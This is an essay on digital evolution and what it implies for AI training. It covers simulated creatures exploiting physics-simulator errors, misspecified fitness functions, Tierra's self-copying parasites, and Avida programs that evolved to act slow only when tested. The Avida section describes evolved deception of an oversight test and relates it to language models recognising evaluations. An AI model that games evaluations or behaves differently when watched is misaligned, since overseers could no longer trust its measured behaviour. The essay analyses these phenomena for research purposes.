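# Simulator Exploits and Evolved Deception in Digital Evolution, and What They Say About AI Training

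## Digital evolution and the question of alien strategies

Digital evolution copies, randomly varies and selects programs, robot controllers or designs inside a computer. Biologists use it to watch evolution with generations that can take seconds, and engineers use it to search for designs that nobody knows how to write down directly. Since 1990 it has also produced many odd results. Simulated creatures gained free energy from errors in their simulated physics, programs behaved one way under test and another way outside it, and robots gave off signals that drew other robots towards poison.

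Writers on artificial intelligence cite these cases as evidence that selection produces strategies alien to the designer and does not by itself produce human-like dispositions. That conclusion would matter for proposals to evolve human-like AI. It might also matter for today's large AI models, though developers train those mostly by a different method, starting with human writing.

Digital evolution is possible because evolution needs no particular material. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand cases from the field, uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's definition that evolution happens wherever things replicate, the copies vary, and some variants compete better than others. A list of numbers in a computer's memory can meet those conditions, just as DNA does.

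### The evolutionary loop

Take a simulated robot with four legs and two motorised joints in each leg. The experimenter wants it to walk and has no idea which movements would do it. Suppose that each joint swings back and forth as a sine wave,

angle(t) = A · sin(2πft + φ),

where A sets how far the joint swings, f how often, and φ at what point in the cycle it starts. Three numbers per joint and eight joints make 24 numbers, and these fix the whole gait. That string of 24 numbers is the robot's genome: the thing that the computer copies and mutates, and that determines what the robot does. (Many experiments evolve the weights of a small neural network instead. The loop is the same.)

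The run begins with, say, 300 genomes of random numbers. The computer loads each one into the simulated robot, lets the robot move for ten simulated seconds, and records how far it got. With nearly all of the genomes, the robot just twitches on the spot. One happens to make it lurch thirty centimetres, much farther than the others.

Next comes selection. A simple rule keeps the best 60 genomes and deletes the other 240. Another common rule draws parents by a weighted lottery, in which genome i, with fitness F(i), becomes a parent with probability

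p(i) = F(i) / (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(300)),

so that a robot that covered two metres has twice the chance of one that covered one metre.

The computer then fills the empty places with offspring. Recombination builds a child from two parents, for instance by taking each of the 24 numbers from one parent or the other at random. Mutation adds a small random amount to some of the numbers. When the computer tests the new population, most children do worse than their parents and a few do slightly better. It then repeats the process. After a hundred generations and 30,000 trials, the lurching movement may have developed into a gait.

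*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994), a short film of block-shaped creatures that swim and crawl, described this same cycle of testing, selecting, copying, combining and mutating, with a population of several hundred. The cycle has changed little since. *Evolutionary foraging in grids* (2026), which evolves agents that search a grid for food, ranks the population by fitness, copies the top individuals unchanged into the next generation, and fills the rest by lottery, recombination and mutation. The overview *Evolutionary Computing* classes all such methods as generate-and-test, or trial and error, and distinguishes them from others of that kind because they work on a whole population at once.

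The fitness function is the rule that assigns each trial a numerical score. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a walking robot scored by the distance it covers before it falls. Selection uses only this score. The computer has no description of walking, so a robot that covers four metres in one long dive scores the same as one that walks four metres.

The fitness function is misspecified if the score can rise without the robot doing what the experimenter wanted, as with the dive, and fixing this requires a new scoring rule. A simulator exploit is a strategy that raises the score only because the simulated world contains an error. For example, a foot sinks into the floor and the floor throws the robot forward. In that case, the simulator needs to be improved.

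### Selection without a score

Scoring by a fitness function resembles horse breeding, where the breeder decides what counts as a good horse. Other experiments use open-ended selection, in which nobody scores the programs. Programs that can copy themselves share a computer with limited memory and processor time, and those that leave more copies become more common.

Suppose one program needs 80 instructions to copy itself and a mutant needs 40. With equal processor time, the mutant makes two copies while the original makes one. The mutant's copies also reproduce twice as fast, so they soon fill the memory, even though the code contains no explicit rule favoring short programs.

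When an experiment uses a fitness function, the experimenter has a task in mind, and observers can ask whether the evolved agent did it. An open-ended run has no such task, so a program that lives off its neighbours' code is not cheating. The experimenter still writes the rules of the world, though, and those rules can contain mistakes or permit things the experimenter never considered. Experimenters can also add their own test to an open-ended run and delete any program that fails it, in which case the programs again have an intended requirement to meet.

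### What a physics simulator computes

Running thirty thousand ten-second trials on a real robot would take about three and a half days without a pause, and the early generations could damage it, so researchers use a simulator. The simulator stores the position and velocity of every part of the robot. It uses these to calculate the forces on each part (gravity, the motors, friction and contact with the ground), then the accelerations those forces produce, and then where each part will be a moment later.

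That "moment" is the time step. Real motion is continuous, and a computer approximates it by jumping from one instant to the next. The simplest scheme, the Euler method, takes the present position x, velocity v and acceleration a, and for a step of length h sets

new x = x + h·v, new v = v + h·a.

It treats velocity and acceleration as constant during the step, although both change, and the error can add energy. For a weight swinging on a frictionless spring with angular frequency ω, the two formulas multiply the energy by (1 + h²ω²) at every step. With h = 0.01 seconds and ω = 10 per second, the energy grows by 1% per step, and after one simulated second the spring holds about 2.7 times the energy it started with, when the amount should not have changed. At ω = 50 the gain is 25% per step, so fast, jerky motion gains far more energy than slow motion.

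Contact with the ground causes another problem. A foot moving down at 3 metres per second travels 3 centimetres in a hundredth of a second. If the simulator updates at that interval, the foot can be just above the floor at one step and 3 centimetres inside it at the next, and the simulator never registers the moment of contact. Many simulators then apply an upward force that grows with the depth of the overlap. This force pushes at full strength as the foot moves out, even though it did nothing to slow the foot on its way in.

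Smaller steps shrink these errors but take longer to compute. *CENIC* (Kurtz and Castro, 2025) describes this trade-off in current robotics simulators such as MuJoCo, Drake and Isaac Sim. Most of them step through time with a method from computer graphics and games, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Simulation tools for aircraft and cars instead compute each step twice, using formulas of different precision, and treat the gap between the answers as an estimate of the error. They then shorten the step until the gap is small enough. Robotics simulators have mostly avoided this approach because hard contacts force the steps to become tiny. Kurtz and Castro say their method controls error this way at speeds comparable to those of the usual simulators.

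Shortening the time step does not remove every error, either. In some widely used contact models, including MuJoCo's, a sliding object hovers slightly above the surface. This error comes from the equations themselves, and Kurtz and Castro note that it does not vanish as the step shrinks.

### Two controllers with the same score

Suppose the simulator is perfect and two gaits both carry the robot exactly eight metres. One is a trot, with diagonal legs moving together, and the other is a lopsided hop. The fitness function ranks them equally, so which will evolve?

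Whether evolution finds a hop or a trot depends on how many genomes produce each. Suppose that out of every billion random genomes, a million hop for eight metres and a hundred trot for eight metres. A search that drew genomes at random would find ten thousand hoppers for every trotter. Evolution does not draw purely at random, but the hop is still more likely to appear first. If the hopping genomes differ by only a few mutations, a mutated copy of one will usually hop as well, so the lineage survives the mutations.

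Inductive bias is the tendency of a search or training method to find some solutions rather than others that score equally well. It depends on the whole setup, including how the genome encodes the gait, how mutation changes the genome, and where the search starts.

A physical experiment by Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici comes close to the example. They built robots with two wheels and two light sensors, and evolved the strength of the connections between sensors and wheels so that the robots would drive to a lamp. In Valentino Braitenberg's well-known hand-designed solution, each sensor drives the opposite wheel, which turns the robot gently towards the light. Many of the evolved robots instead reached the lamp by spinning in lopsided circles. According to Lehman and colleagues, an extremely large part of the space of possible genomes produces spinning, while Braitenberg's solution needs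 a delicate balance and takes up a tiny part. Spinning also kept working at higher motor speeds and got stuck in corners less often, so some of its success was due to ordinary fitness.

Gradient descent, the method used to train most large AI models, has its own inductive biases. It repeatedly calculates how the error changes with each of a network's weights and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. *Identity Crisis* (2019) studied networks that learn to reproduce the image they receive. For a single-layer network, this problem has infinitely many solutions, and gradient descent reaches a particular one that can be calculated in advance with a formula.

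A human-like bias would be an inductive bias toward the behaviour, concepts or motives that people have. Nothing in the robot's loop creates such a bias. Another system might have one, but establishing that would require evidence about that system.

### Three senses of "alien"

People who call an evolved strategy alien may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

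People who call an evolved strategy alien may mean that it surprised the experimenter. Lehman and colleagues define surprise as an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, and they acknowledge that it is subjective. They also observe that experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what will evolve, so the same result can surprise a newcomer but not a veteran.

They may mean that the strategy is unlike human engineering, which one can judge by comparing designs, without asking whether anyone was surprised. An electronic circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved worked worse once he switched off components outside its main powered circuit, which no engineer would have expected to matter. An ordinary design can also be surprising. When Peter Bentley set out to evolve furniture in the 1990s, professional designers told him that a computer could not invent even a table. His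 system produced several, including the classic kind with four legs.

They may instead mean that the agent wants something people do not. That claim requires an agent that has wants, but the robot's 24 numbers only make eight joints swing. They contain no representation of distance, let alone a desire for it. Even when an agent does have motives, strange behavior is weak evidence that those motives are strange. A lawyer who exploits a badly drafted contract, for example, usually does so for familiar reasons.

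The term "alien strategy" is best reserved for a strategy that a human designer would neither choose nor expect, which combines the first two senses. Alien motives are different, and the argument from digital evolution to AI has to justify inferring them from alien strategies.

### The inference in four steps

Laid out in full, that argument makes four claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

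1. *Evolved agents often find unintended strategies.* The word that needs support is "often". A documented case proves that such a thing can happen, but a rate needs a denominator, the number of runs in which nothing odd occurred, and researchers seldom publish those. Complete records of every run in a project would help. So would the survey of practitioners that Lehman and colleagues propose, though it would count reports of surprise, which is the most subjective of the three senses.

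2. *This comes from selection itself, and not from a few faulty set-ups.* Here it matters what happens after a repair. If the experimenter corrects the simulator and the population then evolves the intended behaviour, the fault lay largely in the set-up. If a fresh exploit follows each correction, selection pressure looks more like the cause. Cases from unrelated laboratories and simulators count for more than several from one program. It would also help to run a different search method on the same flawed task, since an exploit that any competent optimiser finds tells us about optimisation in general and little about evolution.

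3. *Strange behaviour is evidence about dispositions or values.* A disposition is a tendency that holds across circumstances, so the useful test changes the circumstances. Take the robot that the floor throws forward, and put it in a simulator with a sound floor. If it flails on the spot, it had a trick that fitted one world. If it found another way to cover ground, there would be some reason to speak of a goal. Inspection of the controller bears on this as well, because a network with a handful of connections has little room for goals of any kind. Someone who accepts the first two claims and rejects this one still has a lesson about scoring rules, but none about values.

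4. *Large-scale AI training shares the relevant features.* Which features are relevant depends on how much the argument is meant to prove. For a conclusion about flawed scores, it may be enough that training also pushes up an automatic score. For a conclusion about values, the source of the inductive bias matters, and so does the starting point: random genomes in one case, and in the other a network that has already learned to predict human text, the stage that developers call pretraining. Direct comparisons of evolution and gradient training on one task are evidence here, as are records of what trained models do when their reward has a hole in it. Research on where a network's bias comes from bears on it too. Many researchers have credited gradient descent with the preference of neural networks for simple solutions, but *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) points to work on untrained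 networks in which the architecture alone accounts for it. To the extent that this holds, evolving a network and training it by gradients would share part of their bias, because they would share the network.

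## Self-replicating programs that exploited each other and a test, from 1990

In 1990 Tom Ray, a biologist at the University of Delaware, put one self-copying program into a block of computer memory and let it multiply. His system, Tierra, is an early case of open-ended selection without a fitness function. Ray (1991) explained this choice in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, arguing that artificial selection could never be as creative as natural selection because freely evolving programs would discover ways of exploiting one another "that we would never think of".

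### How a Tierra program found its code

Tierra's memory, which Ray called the soup, held 60,000 instructions. The first program, the ancestor, was 80 instructions long and only copied itself. Each program had its own simulated processor, and the processors took short turns. Once the soup was about 80% full, a routine called the reaper began deleting programs, generally the older ones and those that had made the most errors. Mutations came mostly from copying, during which Tierra flipped about one random bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied.

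Ray designed Tierra's language to tolerate such damage. In ordinary machine code, a jump instruction contains the exact numerical address of its target, and almost any random change breaks the program. Tierra uses templates instead, which are short runs of two instructions, written here as 0 and 1, that do nothing when executed. The language has 32 instructions in all. A program marks a place in its code with a template and reaches it with a jump or call followed by the complementary template, in which every 0 becomes a 1 and every 1 a 0. For example, the ancestor's copying routine begins with 1 1 0 0. To use it, the program issues a call followed by 0 0 1 1, and Tierra searches memory in both directions for the nearest 1 1 0 0. Ray took the idea from molecules in a cell, which interact because their surfaces fit together, without using coordinates.

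The search could continue beyond the program's own code, with a usual limit of 200 to 400 instructions, several times the length of the ancestor. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting one another's memory, but any program could read and execute its neighbour's code.

### Parasites, and what followed them

A single flipped bit could produce a parasite. The ancestor measured its own length by finding a template at its beginning (1 1 1 1) and another at its end (1 1 1 0), then subtracting one address from the other. A mutation in instruction 42 changed the copying routine's template from 1 1 0 0 to 1 1 1 0, the same as the end template. The mutant therefore stopped measuring a little more than halfway along, calculated its length as 45 instructions, and copied only those to its daughter.

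That daughter has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. But if an ancestor is close enough, the daughter's call finds the ancestor's copying routine. The daughter's processor then runs that code and makes another 45-instruction program.

Parasites did not harm their hosts directly, but they competed with them for memory and processor time. In these runs Tierra's time-sharing rule favoured small programs, and a parasite had little more than half as much code to copy as its host. But when hosts became scarce, most parasites had no copying routine within reach, their calls failed, and the errors moved them up the reaper's queue. The hosts then recovered, and the cycle repeated.

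Some programs of 79 instructions resisted the parasites. When Ray placed a 45-instruction parasite between two of them, it reproduced a few times and then died out. The same parasite persisted indefinitely when placed between two ancestors. It later gave rise to a 51-instruction descendant that could live off the resistant hosts.

Another 80-instruction program, which Ray named a hyper-parasite, differed from the ancestor in 19 places and took over the parasites' processors. The ancestor's copying routine ends by returning control to whichever program called it, but this version jumped into the hyper-parasite's own reproduction loop instead. The hyper-parasite also measured itself again after every copy, which loaded its own location and length into the processor. A parasite's processor that ran this code copied the hyper-parasite from then on. Ray (1996) later illustrated how a hyper-parasite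 could use the captured processor and its own to produce two daughters at once.

Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, leaving the memory full of closely related programs. A 61-instruction form then spread that could reproduce only next to its own kind. The earlier hyper-parasites had jumped to a template at their beginning to measure themselves again after each copy, but this form jumped to a template at its end. The jump worked only if a similar program lay just before it in memory, because the processor then landed in the neighbour's tail and ran on into the form's own beginning. Eventually 27-instruction cheaters lodged between these cooperators and captured the processor as it passed.

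Ray had expected to tinker, perhaps for years, before anything interesting happened. According to Lehman and colleagues, Tierra produced a complex ecology the first time it ran without crashing.

This kind of parasitism depended on two of Ray's rules, which let programs execute each other's code and let their searches run past their own boundaries. The time-sharing rule also mattered. Small parasites proliferated when it favoured short programs, whereas in long runs where it favoured no particular size, programs of around 80 instructions abruptly gave way to programs of 400 to 800. But Ray did not write parasitism, resistance or cheating into the system. Each new form arose through selection, because the previous one had created an opening for it.

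Ray saw a practical drawback in evolution without a set task. He quoted the theorist Peter Cariani's warning that devices that develop their own criteria of success would be of little use to people, because those criteria might differ from ours. Such a conflict arose in Avida, a later system in which an experimenter did have a requirement.

### Ofria's test and its three repairs

Avida also runs populations of self-copying programs, but it can reward them for doing useful work. Carl Zimmer's article in Discover (2005) describes how the physicist Chris Adami gave the programs numbers at regular intervals in the late 1990s and made any that processed them reproduce faster. A program that read a number and repeated it gained some speed, and one that added two numbers gained more. Within six months, his programs could add.

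Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who had been Adami's student, was studying how programs adapt to high mutation rates. A lineage can do well under those conditions because it copies itself quickly or because it is robust, meaning that mutations do it little harm. To study robustness alone, Ofria needed to keep copying speed from improving.

The case probably dates from 2001 or a little earlier. Lehman and colleagues place it within research for which they cite *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001), by Claus Wilke, Ofria and three colleagues, which the journal received in December 2000. Zimmer, writing four years later, said Ofria's experiment happened "not long ago", which fits an early date only loosely. The 2001 paper shows why the distinction between copying speed and robustness to mutation mattered. Its experiments evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors,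 one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the dominant program from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population. When the two programs competed at increasing mutation rates, the slower one eventually won in all 12 pairs, because mutations damaged it less.

Whenever a mutation occurred, Ofria paused the system and ran the new program by itself in a separate test environment to see how fast it copied itself. He deleted any mutant that was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed flat at first, as he had intended, but then began to rise.

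He eventually found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that programs had evolved to shut down when they received them. In the account by Lehman and colleagues, the programs stopped replicating, while in Zimmer's they stopped processing numbers and so did none of the rewarded work. Either response would pass a test that removed only mutants faster than their parents. In the main population, where the inputs varied, the same programs did the work and copied themselves quickly.

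Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the inputs in the main population, so that programs could not recognize the test by its inputs. This helped, but replication rates still rose. The programs now did the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A mutant that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of not doing it during the test, and if it passed, it could then benefit from the task in the main population.

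Ofria's third repair worked. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent in the main population and removed, in real time, any program that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Because he measured replication where it occurred, instead of predicting it from behaviour in a separate test, a program could not copy itself faster without the increase showing up in the measurement.

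### Why doing the task half the time pays

The following numbers illustrate how the second evasion works; they do not come from Ofria's runs. Suppose 100 mutants acquire a task that doubles copying speed, and each does it half the time. The test catches half of them, so 50 survive. Since they copy at double speed half the time and at normal speed otherwise, their numbers grow on average by a factor of 1.5 per generation relative to their rivals. After one generation there are 75 for every 100 there would have been without the task or the test. After two generations there are 112.5, so the mutants have more than recovered the loss. After ten, they are nearly 29 times as numerous as they would have been.

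More generally, let q be the share of the time that a mutant does the task. It passes the test with probability 1 − q and then grows by a factor of 1 + q per generation, so its expected relative number after n generations is

(1 − q)(1 + q)ⁿ.

This is zero at q = 1, since a program that always does the task never passes, and it stays at one when q = 0. It is highest at q = (n − 1)/(n + 1), which rises with the number of generations a lineage goes untested. Over ten generations, the best q is about 0.82. A mutant that risky usually fails the test, but the few that pass multiply fast enough to more than make up for those that fail.

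All this assumes that each lineage is tested only once, with no further mutation to trigger another test. If every copy faced the same test in every generation, the lineage's relative numbers would change by a factor of (1 − q)(1 + q), or 1 − q², which is always less than one. A lineage that did the task half the time would then shrink by a quarter per generation relative to the others. The weakness that remained after Ofria randomised the inputs was therefore partly that a single lucky pass protected all of a mutant's unmutated descendants.

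### Deception without a model of the tester

Both evasions are functional deception, meaning behaviour that misleads a receiver to the sender's benefit, whether or not the sender intends it. The receiver here was Ofria's test, which measured the program as slow, so the program survived and copied itself quickly elsewhere.

Ofria described the first evasion to Zimmer as though the programs had said to themselves, "Let's play dead", but the mechanism needs no such thought. Suppose a mutant has a new stretch of code that processes most numbers correctly but happens to fail on the numbers in the test. The test detects no gain in speed, so the mutant survives, while every mutant whose new code works on all numbers is deleted. Over many mutations, the improvements that accumulate are the ones that fail on the test numbers. To "recognise" the test in this sense, a program needs only a condition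 in its code that those numbers trigger, without any representation of Ofria, of deletion, or of a difference between being tested and being free.

The second evasion is even clearer evidence on this point. The programs still evaded the test after its inputs came from the same distribution as those in their normal environment, so the inputs no longer distinguished the two. A program could do the task irregularly by following one simple rule, such as doing it only when an input number is even. Such a rule contains no information about a tester. Language models that recognise evaluations have trained on human writing about tests, whereas Avida programs only ever received numbers.

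When Ofria changed the inputs, the programs that depended on the old numbers lost their protection, and new mutants spread in their place. Mutation and selection kept producing variants while speed was rewarded, without any single program persisting in trying to get past him. This is some evidence that selection pressure was responsible, and that the constant inputs were only the easiest way past the test. The success of the third repair suggests that the pressure also had limits.

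The Avida case is weaker evidence than Ray's. Ray published the code of his ancestor program and traced the first parasite to a particular bit, so another programmer can check the mechanism. The Avida account comes from Ofria's recollections, in two versions that disagree about what the programs stopped doing. Neither version includes an evolved program's code or the number of runs.

### Familiar strategies in unfamiliar code

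Both cases have familiar counterparts, so neither is a good example of an alien strategy, meaning one that no human would expect. Ray told the University of Delaware's magazine, Messenger, that his programs' constant exploitation of one another "is just the way it works in the biological world". Viruses, for example, reproduce with the machinery of the cells they infect. Lehman and colleagues compare Ofria's test to a predator, and opossums and many insects go limp when a predator seizes them. Similarly, factory workers have often slowed down during timed trials that set their quotas.

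The programs in Tierra resembled hosts and parasites in more than the biological names that Ray, a biologist, gave them. Their numbers rose and fell in the cycles that ecologists describe with the Lotka–Volterra equations for predators and prey. Ray also ran a community of 20 host sizes without parasites, and after 30 million instructions only eight sizes were left. When he repeated the run with one parasite added and let it go on somewhat longer, 16 sizes remained, counting the parasite. Ecologists know this effect from nature, where a predator or parasite can hold back the strongest competitors and so let weaker ones survive.

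In one Tierra run, programs evolved that had lost the template marking their end. They located their beginning and a marker in their middle, subtracted one position from the other to get half their length, and doubled the result. A programmer can follow this method but would be unlikely to choose it, because it fails if the marker moves off centre. In Avida, some of the methods that Adami's adding programs used were obvious, but others seemed to him "completely insane".

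So a programmer reading the code would find more that is unfamiliar than a biologist watching the population would. This makes some sense, because many different sequences of instructions can take over a neighbour's copying routine or get past a test, and selection doesn't favour the ones that people find readable. The strategies depend more on the situation. Where code lies unguarded, a program that uses it doesn't have to carry its own, and where a test removes fast programs, a fast program that runs slowly during the test will spread. Ofria's programs behaved much like the opossum and the factory worker, although they faced no predator or quota.

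## Simulated creatures that exploited errors in their physics, from 1994

The worlds of Tierra and Avida did not imitate any real environment, so none of their rules could be physically false. But designers of simulated robots and animals want the simulated world to behave like the real one, and wherever it doesn't, a simulated body may be able to move in ways that no real body could.

Some of the best-known cases, though, exploited a misspecified fitness function rather than errors in the physics. The difference is that these creatures would still score well in a perfect simulator, where simulator exploits would stop working.

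### Falling towers and a somersaulting pole

Karl Sims's system evolved bodies as well as behaviour. The genome set the size and number of a creature's blocks, the joints between them, and the small neural network that drove the joints. To evolve movement on land, Sims scored each creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. Lehman and colleagues report that he had hoped for clever limbs or snake-like motions. Instead, the creatures became tall and rigid and moved by falling over. Some somersaulted as they fell, which carried them farther.

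A uniform pole shows why this strategy works. If a pole of height H topples about its foot, its centre moves sideways by H/2, which over ten seconds averages H/20 metres per second. A ten-metre pole scores half a metre per second without any working joints. Every mutation that makes the pole taller raises the score, whereas a mutation that adds a leg helps only if the network also moves the leg at the right moments. The pole would also fall in a perfect simulator, so the strategy doesn't depend on an error in the physics.

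Sims solved the problem by making the creatures fall before the scored trial began. With friction and muscle forces switched off, the simulator ran until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. He also guarded against the same trick when pairs of creatures competed for control of a cube. Taller creatures had to start farther back, which made it harder to win by toppling onto the cube.

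Peter Krcah, at Charles University in Prague, ran into the problem twice in a row while breeding creatures to jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres. But it occasionally produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

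Krcah then scored the height reached by the block that had started closest to the ground. A motionless tower now gained nothing from being tall, because its lowest block stayed where it was. Some of the new creatures were still extremely tall, and their measured jumps had improved nearly tenfold. When he watched them, he saw a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so the foot swung up. Because the foot had started as the lowest block, the simulator recorded its height as a jump.

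A real pole could also do this. Krcah wanted the whole body to leave the ground, but his corrected score measured the height of only one block, and a longer pole lifted that block higher. Measuring the lowest point of the body at each moment would have removed most of the reward, because the head was near the ground while the foot was in the air.

### Energy from the time step

To simulate water for his swimming creatures, Sims switched off gravity and added a drag force on every moving surface. His first simulator used the Euler method, which worked well for typical motion. But some creatures evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the method's errors added up to free energy that drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds.

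The weight on a frictionless spring, whose energy the Euler method multiplies by 1 + h²ω² at every step, gives an idealised picture of how this works. The factor follows from the spring's acceleration, −ω²x. For a weight of unit mass, one step gives

new x = x + hv, new v = v − hω²x.

The energy of the weight and spring together is E = ½(v² + ω²x²). Putting in the new values gives

new E = ½[(v − hω²x)² + ω²(x + hv)²].

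When we multiply this out, the first square contributes −2hω²xv and the second contributes +2hω²xv. These cancel, and what remains is

new E = ½(v² + ω²x²)(1 + h²ω²) = E(1 + h²ω²).

The energy therefore grows at every step, whatever the position and velocity. With h = 0.01 seconds, one simulated second takes a hundred steps. Over that second, the energy grows by a factor of 1.04 at ω = 2, where each swing takes about three seconds, and by a factor of about 50 at ω = 20, where there are about three swings a second.

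Drag helps to hide the error. Suppose the water slows the weight with an acceleration of −γv. Energy then grows by an average factor of 1 + h²ω² − hγ per step, so it builds up only if ω² exceeds γ/h. With γ = 1 per second and the same time step, the threshold is ω = 10. The slow wag now loses about 60% of its energy in a second, much as it should, while the fast one still multiplies its energy by about 19. An experimenter who tested this simulator with ordinary paddling strokes would not notice the error.

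Small parts have an advantage here because a lighter weight swings faster on a given spring. Cutting the mass to a quarter doubles the angular frequency, ω. Sims limited the strength of each joint in proportion to the cross-section of the parts it connected, so a small part should have made a weak paddle, but the integration error could supply energy that the simulated muscle could not.

Nick Cheney and his colleagues encountered a related error nearly twenty years later, when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator adjusted its time step for each robot, using shorter steps for robots with many cells because it treated them as less stable. Lehman and colleagues describe robots that evolved to have only a few cells and so received a long time step. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps. The simulator then pushed those cells back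 up, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground.

A rough calculation connects this to the twitching swimmers. Suppose a cell of mass m moves down at speed v, and the floor pushes back like a spring of stiffness k. In one time step h, the cell can sink up to vh into the floor before the floor reacts. That overlap holds up to ½k(vh)² of energy, which is kh²/m times the cell's kinetic energy of ½mv². Since a mass m on a spring of stiffness k has ω² = k/m, this ratio is h²ω² again. Doubling the time step quadruples it, so a bonus equal to a quarter of the cell's kinetic energy would grow to equal all of it.

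Sims's creatures could exploit errors only by moving in ways that his simulator calculated badly. In Cheney's system, the genome also affected the simulator's accuracy, because the body plan determined the time step. Selection for speed could therefore favour bodies that were simulated less accurately.

In another exploit, some creatures that Sims evolved to jump knocked the corners of two of their own parts together at a particular angle, and a bug in the collision code threw them into the air. Sims has published a blooper video showing some of the creatures' unexpected ways of cheating.

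The other case came from NERO, a video game released in 2005 in which players train robot soldiers that evolve during play. Players put up walls to teach the robots to go around obstacles. During development, the robots repeatedly evolved a wiggle that let them climb up and over the vertical walls because of a little-known bug in the Torque game engine.

### Forces that became zero and atoms at one point

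In 1997 Robert Feldt, a software engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, evolved control programs for a system that stops aircraft on a short runway. An incoming plane hooks a cable attached to two drums of tape, and the program sets the brake pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the problem to be hard and to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, and they seemed to stop even heavy bombers smoothly.

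He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator. According to Lehman and colleagues, the programs created forces so large that the computer could not store the number, which rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer returns to 00000 after 99999. The simulator then sometimes recorded no force on the aircraft, hook, cable or pilot.

Feldt set out the system's requirements in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* (1999). A program had to stop the plane within 335 metres, keep the force on the cable below 360 kilonewtons, keep the pilot's deceleration below 2.8 times gravity, and stay within the aircraft's structural limit. It received penalties on these four counts, and a perfect program had a total penalty of zero. A recorded force of zero would score well because the last three requirements are upper limits on force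 or its effects, and zero meets all of them.

The value is also impossible, because a plane with no force acting on it would run off the end. The heaviest fast planes carried 88.1 million joules of energy, and removing that over 335 metres takes an average force of about 263 kilonewtons, even if the braking is perfectly even. The overflow most likely corrupted the record of stress at the hook while the rest of the simulator continued to slow the plane, but the published account leaves this open. It also omits a technical step. Lehman and colleagues call the error a floating-point overflow, but standard floating-point numbers become "infinity" when they get too large, whereas integers roll over. The simulator may have converted between the two.

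William Punch, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, worked with physicists who were looking for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, similar to the hollow buckyball. The physicists already had a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and the search used the energy it calculated as the fitness function. The search returned arrangements with very low energy in which all the atoms sat at the same point in space. According to Lehman and colleagues, the physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, while Punch's team asked why the model didn't rule this out.

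A well-tested model can fail like this because people test it at the distances that atoms normally keep. One standard formula, the Buckingham potential, gives the energy of two atoms at distance r as

E(r) = A·e^(−Br) − C/r⁶,

with positive constants A, B and C. The first part represents repulsion and the second attraction. At ordinary distances, with suitable constants, the formula describes real atoms well. But as r approaches zero, the repulsion can never exceed A, while the attraction grows without limit, so the formula gives two atoms at the same point an energy of minus infinity. Punch's colleagues may have used a different formula, but any model fitted to normal distances can have a similar hole.

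The carbon case fits better with the cases of faulty physics than with the misspecified fitness functions, where Lehman and colleagues put it. Real carbon atoms piled on one point would not have low energy, and a perfect model would have given the arrangement a poor score. Their classification is still reasonable, since the energy model was the fitness function.

### Patches and what evolved after them

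Most of these researchers fixed the particular fault and ran the experiment again, with mixed results.

| Case | Repair | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Sims's falling towers | Let the body collapse before scoring it | Creatures that crawled, hopped or walked |
| Krcah's static towers | Scored the block that started lowest | Somersaulting poles |
| Sims's twitching and self-collision | Corrected the physics code | Varied movement within the laws of physics |
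| Feldt's aircraft brake | Not described | Controllers with believable failures |
| Punch's overlapping atoms | Ruled out atoms at the same point | Low energies that broke another physical law |
| NERO's wall-climbers | Closed the loophole | Robots that walked around walls |
| Cheney's vibrating robots | More damping at the ground, a larger minimum size and a different time-step rule | More realistic movement |

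Sims's later simulator estimated its error at each step and adjusted the step length accordingly, an approach that Kurtz and Castro say developers of robotics simulators have mostly avoided. It also went back and shortened a step if two parts had sunk too far into each other. In Punch's case, the physicists ended the collaboration after the second violation.

Feldt later evolved 400 controllers and tested each on 10,000 combinations of mass and speed. Many braked light, fast planes too hard or failed to stop the heaviest fast ones in time, and some did better on one problem at the expense of the other, a trade-off that any real brake faces. These failures are useful because a controller that still benefited from the overflow would have had little reason to exceed the force limits. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Feldt called the environment that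 scores the programs "a single point of failure", because an error in it affects every program.

Checking the numbers alone was not enough for Krcah, because a tenfold improvement looked like success until he watched the creature. Lehman and colleagues therefore advise researchers to look at their simulated solutions regularly, but this only works when a person can see that something is wrong. Someone watching would notice a somersaulting pole but could easily miss a gait that gets a tenth of its speed from an integration error.

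### The reality gap

Engineers discover such errors when they build a real robot. The drop in performance from simulation to reality is called the reality gap. Researchers have tried to reduce it without finding and fixing every error.

One way to discourage such exploits is to add noise to the simulator. Suppose a trick scores 10 when two corners meet at an exact angle and 0.5 otherwise, while an ordinary gait reliably scores 3. The trick scores higher without noise, but if random disturbances make it work in only one trial out of ten, its average falls to 1.45, below the ordinary gait's score.

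In 1995, Nick Jakobi, Phil Husbands and Inman Harvey at the University of Sussex tested how noise in a simulator affects the way evolved controllers behave on a real robot. They used simulators with different amounts of noise to evolve controllers for a small two-wheeled robot, the Khepera, to avoid obstacles and seek light, then loaded the controllers onto a real Khepera. Its behaviour matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was about as strong as the noise in the real robot. With too much noise, a controller can come to depend on random jolts that don't occur in the real world.

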